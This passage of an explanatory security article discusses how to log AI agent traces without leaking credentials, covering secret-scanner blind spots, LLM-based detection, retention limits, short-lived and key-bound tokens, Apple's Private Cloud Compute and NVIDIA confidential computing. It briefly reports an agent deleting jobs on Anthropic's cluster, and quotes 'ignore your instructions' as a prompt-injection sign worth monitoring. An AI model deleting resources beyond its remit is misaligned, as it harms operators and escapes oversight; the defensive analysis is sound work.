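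These tests used source code and generated lines rather than agent traces, and the results depended heavily on the material. TruffleHog found none of the AWS keys when each was alone in a file, but all of them when the matching secret key was next to it. Mishra's scanner had the most false alarms on the generated lines but the fewest on 292,527 lines of real code. Mishra found no statistically significant difference between the tools, because the test covered only ten types of credential.

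Mishra's explanation of the misses is more useful than the scores. To find where a credential ends, the tested version of Gitleaks accepted a match only before certain characters, such as a quotation mark, a space or a semicolon, for six of the nine credential types it detected. It missed the same credential before a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. In a web address, an ampersand follows the credential whenever another value comes next, and agents that call web services write many such addresses. Grafana took its patterns from Gitleaks, but no published test shows whether it also copied this fault.

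Mishra's own scanner missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, or about one in 64. The first fix solved this but made the scanner miss keys immediately followed by a hyphen. Mishra found the new fault only by rerunning the tests.

Mishra did not test encoded or escaped text, which is common in traces because programs often store one structured record as a string inside another. Encoding probably got the secrets past the filter in the tj-actions case. Chen and colleagues point out that existing detectors look for secrets in source code and don't cover credentials that a script prints into the model's context.

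Software that records agents' sessions has similar gaps. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes one such recorder, lists private keys, JWTs, bearer tokens, passwords and connection strings among the secrets its scanner misses. The recorder scans its files again after redaction and saves the result as a proof, but this proof covers only the patterns that the second scan knows. An earlier paper on the same system, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), reports a planted token that matched none of the scanner's 14 patterns. The researchers blamed the test because the token did not have a real company's format. But many companies issue internal tokens in their own formats, and the recorder had no way to add patterns for them.

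### Can a language model do better?

A language model can use the surrounding text to judge whether a string is a secret, which reduces false alarms. Without this check, false alarms can far outnumber real secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on web pages with 194 known credentials. One scanner, SecretFinder, produced 1,402 false alarms, mostly from identifiers that website software generates. Even if it had found every credential, only 12% of its alerts would have been correct.

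*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small Llama model trained to sort real secrets from false alarms. It scored 0.985 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Half of the test set was real secrets, far more than a scanner would normally find. If only one candidate in 100 were real, and the model were wrong 1.5% of the time on both secrets and harmless strings, its precision would fall to about 40%. The model also only sorts the results of an earlier scan, so it can't find secrets that scan missed.

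Models do less well when they have to find everything sensitive in a document themselves. On *RedactionBench* (2026), a set of 200 documents, the best models available in June scored 0.71 out of 1, even with tools. The benchmark covers private information in general, which is harder to define than a credential. Models released since June may also do better.

A practical filter would therefore combine methods. It can drop known secret fields such as the Authorization header, compare the remaining text with the credentials the company has issued, and check the rest with patterns and a model. Exact comparison catches passwords that look like ordinary words, but the filter then needs access to the company's secrets, or at least to fingerprints of them.

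### Fewer traces in fewer places

If a company deletes traces after 90 days, a thief who breaks in gets at most 90 days of them. If the theft from Cursor's bucket took place in October 2026, a 90-day limit would have deleted most of the traces beforehand. But the limit has to apply to every copy. Cursor kept the traces as training data, and a retention rule for debugging logs often doesn't cover copies made by other teams.

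Deleting records also destroys evidence, as the Storm-0558 investigation showed. A company may discover a break-in a year later and need those records to find out what the intruder read.

Restricting access has fewer drawbacks. STIG Viewer's *Prisma Cloud Compute must not write sensitive data to event logs* (2026) reproduces a security rule for US defense systems that requires organizations to give logs only to people with a need to know and to sanitize them for each audience. For the shop, this could mean letting operations staff see durations and error codes but only the agent's developers open the text. That would not have helped Comet's staff against an intruder with a valid login, but it limits what an intruder can open with each stolen login.

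Vendors don't always need a copy either. According to *Logging, monitoring, and audit*, documentation from the AI workflow company Union.ai, logs stay in customers' own cloud accounts, and Union.ai passes them to the user's screen without storing them. An intruder at the vendor might still intercept logs while someone is viewing them, but would not find an archive. When a vendor needs traces, as Fireworks did, the customer can send a redacted extract with a deletion date, or run the vendor's software in its own environment.

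### One hour or several years

The last defence is to make a stolen credential useless. Suppose a thief copies the shop's trace ten months after the agent used a credential recorded in it.

A token valid for one hour would have expired about ten months before the theft, but a key with no expiry date may well still work. In the earlier two-group example, about 37 of 100 leaked keys still work after ten months. Owners have less reason to revoke a key if nobody knows it is in the trace. At the slow revocation rate that GitGuardian's data imply for old keys, 93 of 100 would still work.

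A one-hour token lifetime offers much less protection if the thief can read new traces as they arrive. At BeyondTrust, an intruder was using a session cookie within 30 minutes of its upload. If agents use one-hour tokens at random points in the tokens' lifetime, half of the tokens will still work 30 minutes after that use.

| Credential in the trace | Thief tries it after 30 minutes | Thief tries it after ten months |
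|---|---|---|
| Key with no expiry date | Works | Works in roughly 37 to 93 of 100 cases |
| Key that the company replaces every 90 days | Nearly always works | Does not work |
| One-hour token | Works in about half of cases | Does not work |
| One-hour token tied to the agent's private key | Does not work without that key | Does not work |
| Key that works only on the company's network | Does not work from outside | Does not work from outside |

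Hartman's design uses a standard called DPoP to tie tokens to a private key. The agent creates a key pair, and the broker binds the token to the public key. The agent then signs each request with the private key, and the service rejects a token without a matching signature. The private key never leaves the agent's machine, so it should not appear in a trace of the request. But it is in the program's memory, so a crash dump could contain both the token and the key. For the many services that don't support DPoP, Hartman would have a proxy check the signature and add the real credential.

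Short token lifetimes fail if the trace also contains the means to get a new token. The Google Workspace skill printed a refresh token next to the access token, so the access token's expiry would not have stopped a thief. Short lifetimes also make long tasks less reliable, because an agent that works for a day has to obtain new tokens repeatedly and stops if the system that issues them is down.

Narrow permissions limit the damage a stolen token can do while it still works. Hartman's sample request is for permission to post in one Slack channel for 60 seconds. Setting permissions this narrowly takes work, because someone has to decide in advance what each agent may do, and an agent's needs vary from task to task. Network restrictions, which Cursor adopted after its break-in, are often easier to add to existing keys, but they don't stop an intruder who is already on the approved network.

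GitHub reports credentials it finds in public code to their issuers, which can then revoke them automatically. The same could work for private traces, but the company would have to scan its own store regularly and report any credentials it found to the systems that issued them. Internal tokens would be the easiest to revoke because the company issues them itself.

Of these measures, short token lifetimes have the strongest case as a defence against the kind of theft Cursor suffered, because they work even when the redaction filter misses a token, the retention rule misses a copy and nobody notices the theft. They do not protect personal data, which does not expire.

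### Apple's servers without a debugger

Apple went much further with the servers that run its larger AI models for iPhone, iPad and Mac users. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that the servers must not keep a user's data after replying, "including via logging or for debugging", and that not even Apple's staff may see it.

Apple was concerned that a new version of an AI service might log user data by mistake, without outsiders being able to tell. A load balancer might also record thousands of requests during troubleshooting, or an administrator might copy private data while backing up a server during an outage. Apple considers rules on staff access insufficient because they are very hard to enforce while someone is using that access in an emergency.

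Apple therefore built the servers without a remote shell, an interactive debugger or general-purpose logging. An allow-list covers the whole machine, so only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a server, after several independent reviews. Users' devices encrypt each request so that only approved servers can read it, which leaves the machines that distribute traffic with nothing readable to log. The servers also regularly recycle the memory areas that handle user data and discard the encryption keys for their data storage at every restart.

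Apple publishes the software of every production build of Private Cloud Compute, and a user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they run published software. Researchers can therefore check for hidden logging instead of trusting a privacy policy, although inspection does not prove that the software has no flaws. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $250,000 for a way to get at a user's request data from outside the protected servers, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with arbitrary permissions.

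The design prevents Apple's engineers from looking up a request when a user complains about a bad answer. They have to reproduce the problem with test data or persuade the user to share the text. SimpleMDM, which makes device-management software, complains that companies also can't report on their employees' use of the service or feed its activity into their security monitoring. SimpleMDM also claims that outsiders can't inspect the system without Apple's help, but they can, using software Apple has published.

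Private Cloud Compute suits requests that end with a reply. It would suit the shop's agent less well, because the agent changes things in other systems and the shop needs to know what it did.

### Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the computer's owner cannot read, even with administrator rights. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, so a company can run a private model on rented hardware without giving the cloud provider access to the weights or prompts.

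The virtual machine has to pass attestation before it receives any secrets, which means the hardware produces a signed report of what is running. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the owner can then release the key that decrypts the model. Someone who steals the encrypted model files can't use them without passing the same check.

NVIDIA describes three modes for its H100 GPU:

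| Mode | Protection | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | None from confidential computing | Available |
| CC-On | Full | Performance counters off |
| CC-DevTools | Partial | Performance counters on |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that CC-On disables the counters because someone could use their measurements of GPU activity to infer what a program is doing. CC-On also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and lets remote administrators see only basic information about the card's health.

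CC-DevTools is a GPU mode that developers use to find out why a program runs slowly under confidential computing. NVIDIA's documents give conflicting accounts of its security. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all encryption stays on, whereas the H100 post describes the mode as running "with security protections disabled". Operators should assume the protections are off and use only test data. According to NVIDIA's release notes, attestation fails for a GPU in this mode, so a model owner who checks attestation would not send it the model's key. The software does not enforce this check, because a GPU in this mode accepts work without waiting for approval.

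The loss of speed is now small. NVIDIA ran a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on its HGX B300 system and measured a 1.0% to 7.5% loss in throughput, depending on the workload. The article's headline figure of 98% performance is therefore closer to the best result than to the worst. The drawbacks for developers are larger. According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), firewalls block profiling tools such as Nsight Systems, a standard function for timing GPU work gives inaccurate results, and several features for sharing GPUs don't work.

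This protection addresses memory dumps by the owner of the hardware, but not data that the program inside sends out. If an inference server in CC-On mode logs prompts and exports them to a vendor, the vendor can read them. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection.

Google's Encrypted Zone, a system for processing private data, has the same problem. In the current developer preview, programs can write anything to their ordinary output, which bypasses the system's controls. In the finished version, Google plans either to disable this output or to require a "break glass" event, an emergency access that leaves a visible record. Developers could still export structured error metrics.

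### Why companies keep full records

Companies keep full records for security as well as for debugging. The Government of Canada's *Event Logging Guidance* calls adequate logging essential for detecting incidents. Elastic (2025) advises companies to log every prompt and output to spot signs of attack, such as a sudden rise in messages containing "ignore your instructions". Elastic benefits from this advice because it sells software for storing and searching logs, but the State Department did discover the Storm-0558 intrusion in a log.

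Agents increase the need for monitoring because they act without a person watching each step. Anthropic, for example, had no monitoring record of the agent that deleted jobs on its cluster.

Customers also want these records. Since August 2026, security teams have been able to export transcripts of employees' Claude Code sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), written from the perspective of the security company Token Security, welcomes this but notes that the export omits local settings and the use of other companies' models. It also argues that a log of an agent's actions does not show whether the agent should have had the access it used. Each export creates another copy of the transcripts, including any credentials in them.

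The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use the systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a postponement, these duties apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. The Act does not generally require them to include the full text of every prompt, and it does not require them to include working passwords.

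### Can a company have both?

Supporters of strict limits argue that investigators rarely need a credential's value, because it is usually enough to know which agent used which credential, when, and for what. Hartman's audit log records this, including the service, permissions and lifetime of each token, but not the token itself. A company without a broker can replace each secret with a fingerprint made with a private key. Investigators could then see that the same password appeared in two sessions without being able to read it.

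Supporters of full records reply that nobody can predict which detail will matter, which is a good reason to keep text but a weak reason to keep credentials in it. Two experiments suggest that careful redaction preserves most of a record's value. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method for identifying which of several agents wrote each part of a text. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders barely changed the results in seven of nine setups and caused a small drop in the other two. *RedAct* (2026) rewrote agent traces to hide the agent's working methods from competitors. The rewritten traces kept 91% to 97% of details useful for auditing, such as tool names and final answers.

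*RedAct* also missed 29.4% of the items it was supposed to hide. That may be acceptable for working methods, since a competitor learns less from an incomplete set, but it would be far too many for passwords. Neither experiment tested whether engineers could still find faults in the redacted traces.

A company can meet most of both sides' needs by keeping different records for different lengths of time:

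| Record | Contents | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Time, agent, tool, permissions, credential's identifier, result | Operations and security staff | At least six months where the AI Act applies, often longer |
| Text store | Redacted prompts, arguments and results | The agent's developers | A few weeks |
| Incident copy | Complete sessions connected to a fault or attack | Investigators, after two people approve | Until the investigation ends |

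The periods are examples, but the separation follows OpenTelemetry's advice to store content apart from traces. Hartman proposes similar rules for emergency access to credentials. Two people have to approve access, it expires after 30 minutes by default, the audit log records it, and a review follows. Such rules slow down opening a complete session during an outage, so a company has to practice using them.

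The arrangement works best when agents also use a broker or short-lived tokens, because the incident copy can then be complete without containing many credentials that still work. The arrangement helps least when an investigation begins after the text store has been emptied. Investigators could still see from the event log that an agent sent a refund to the wrong customer, but they might never learn why.
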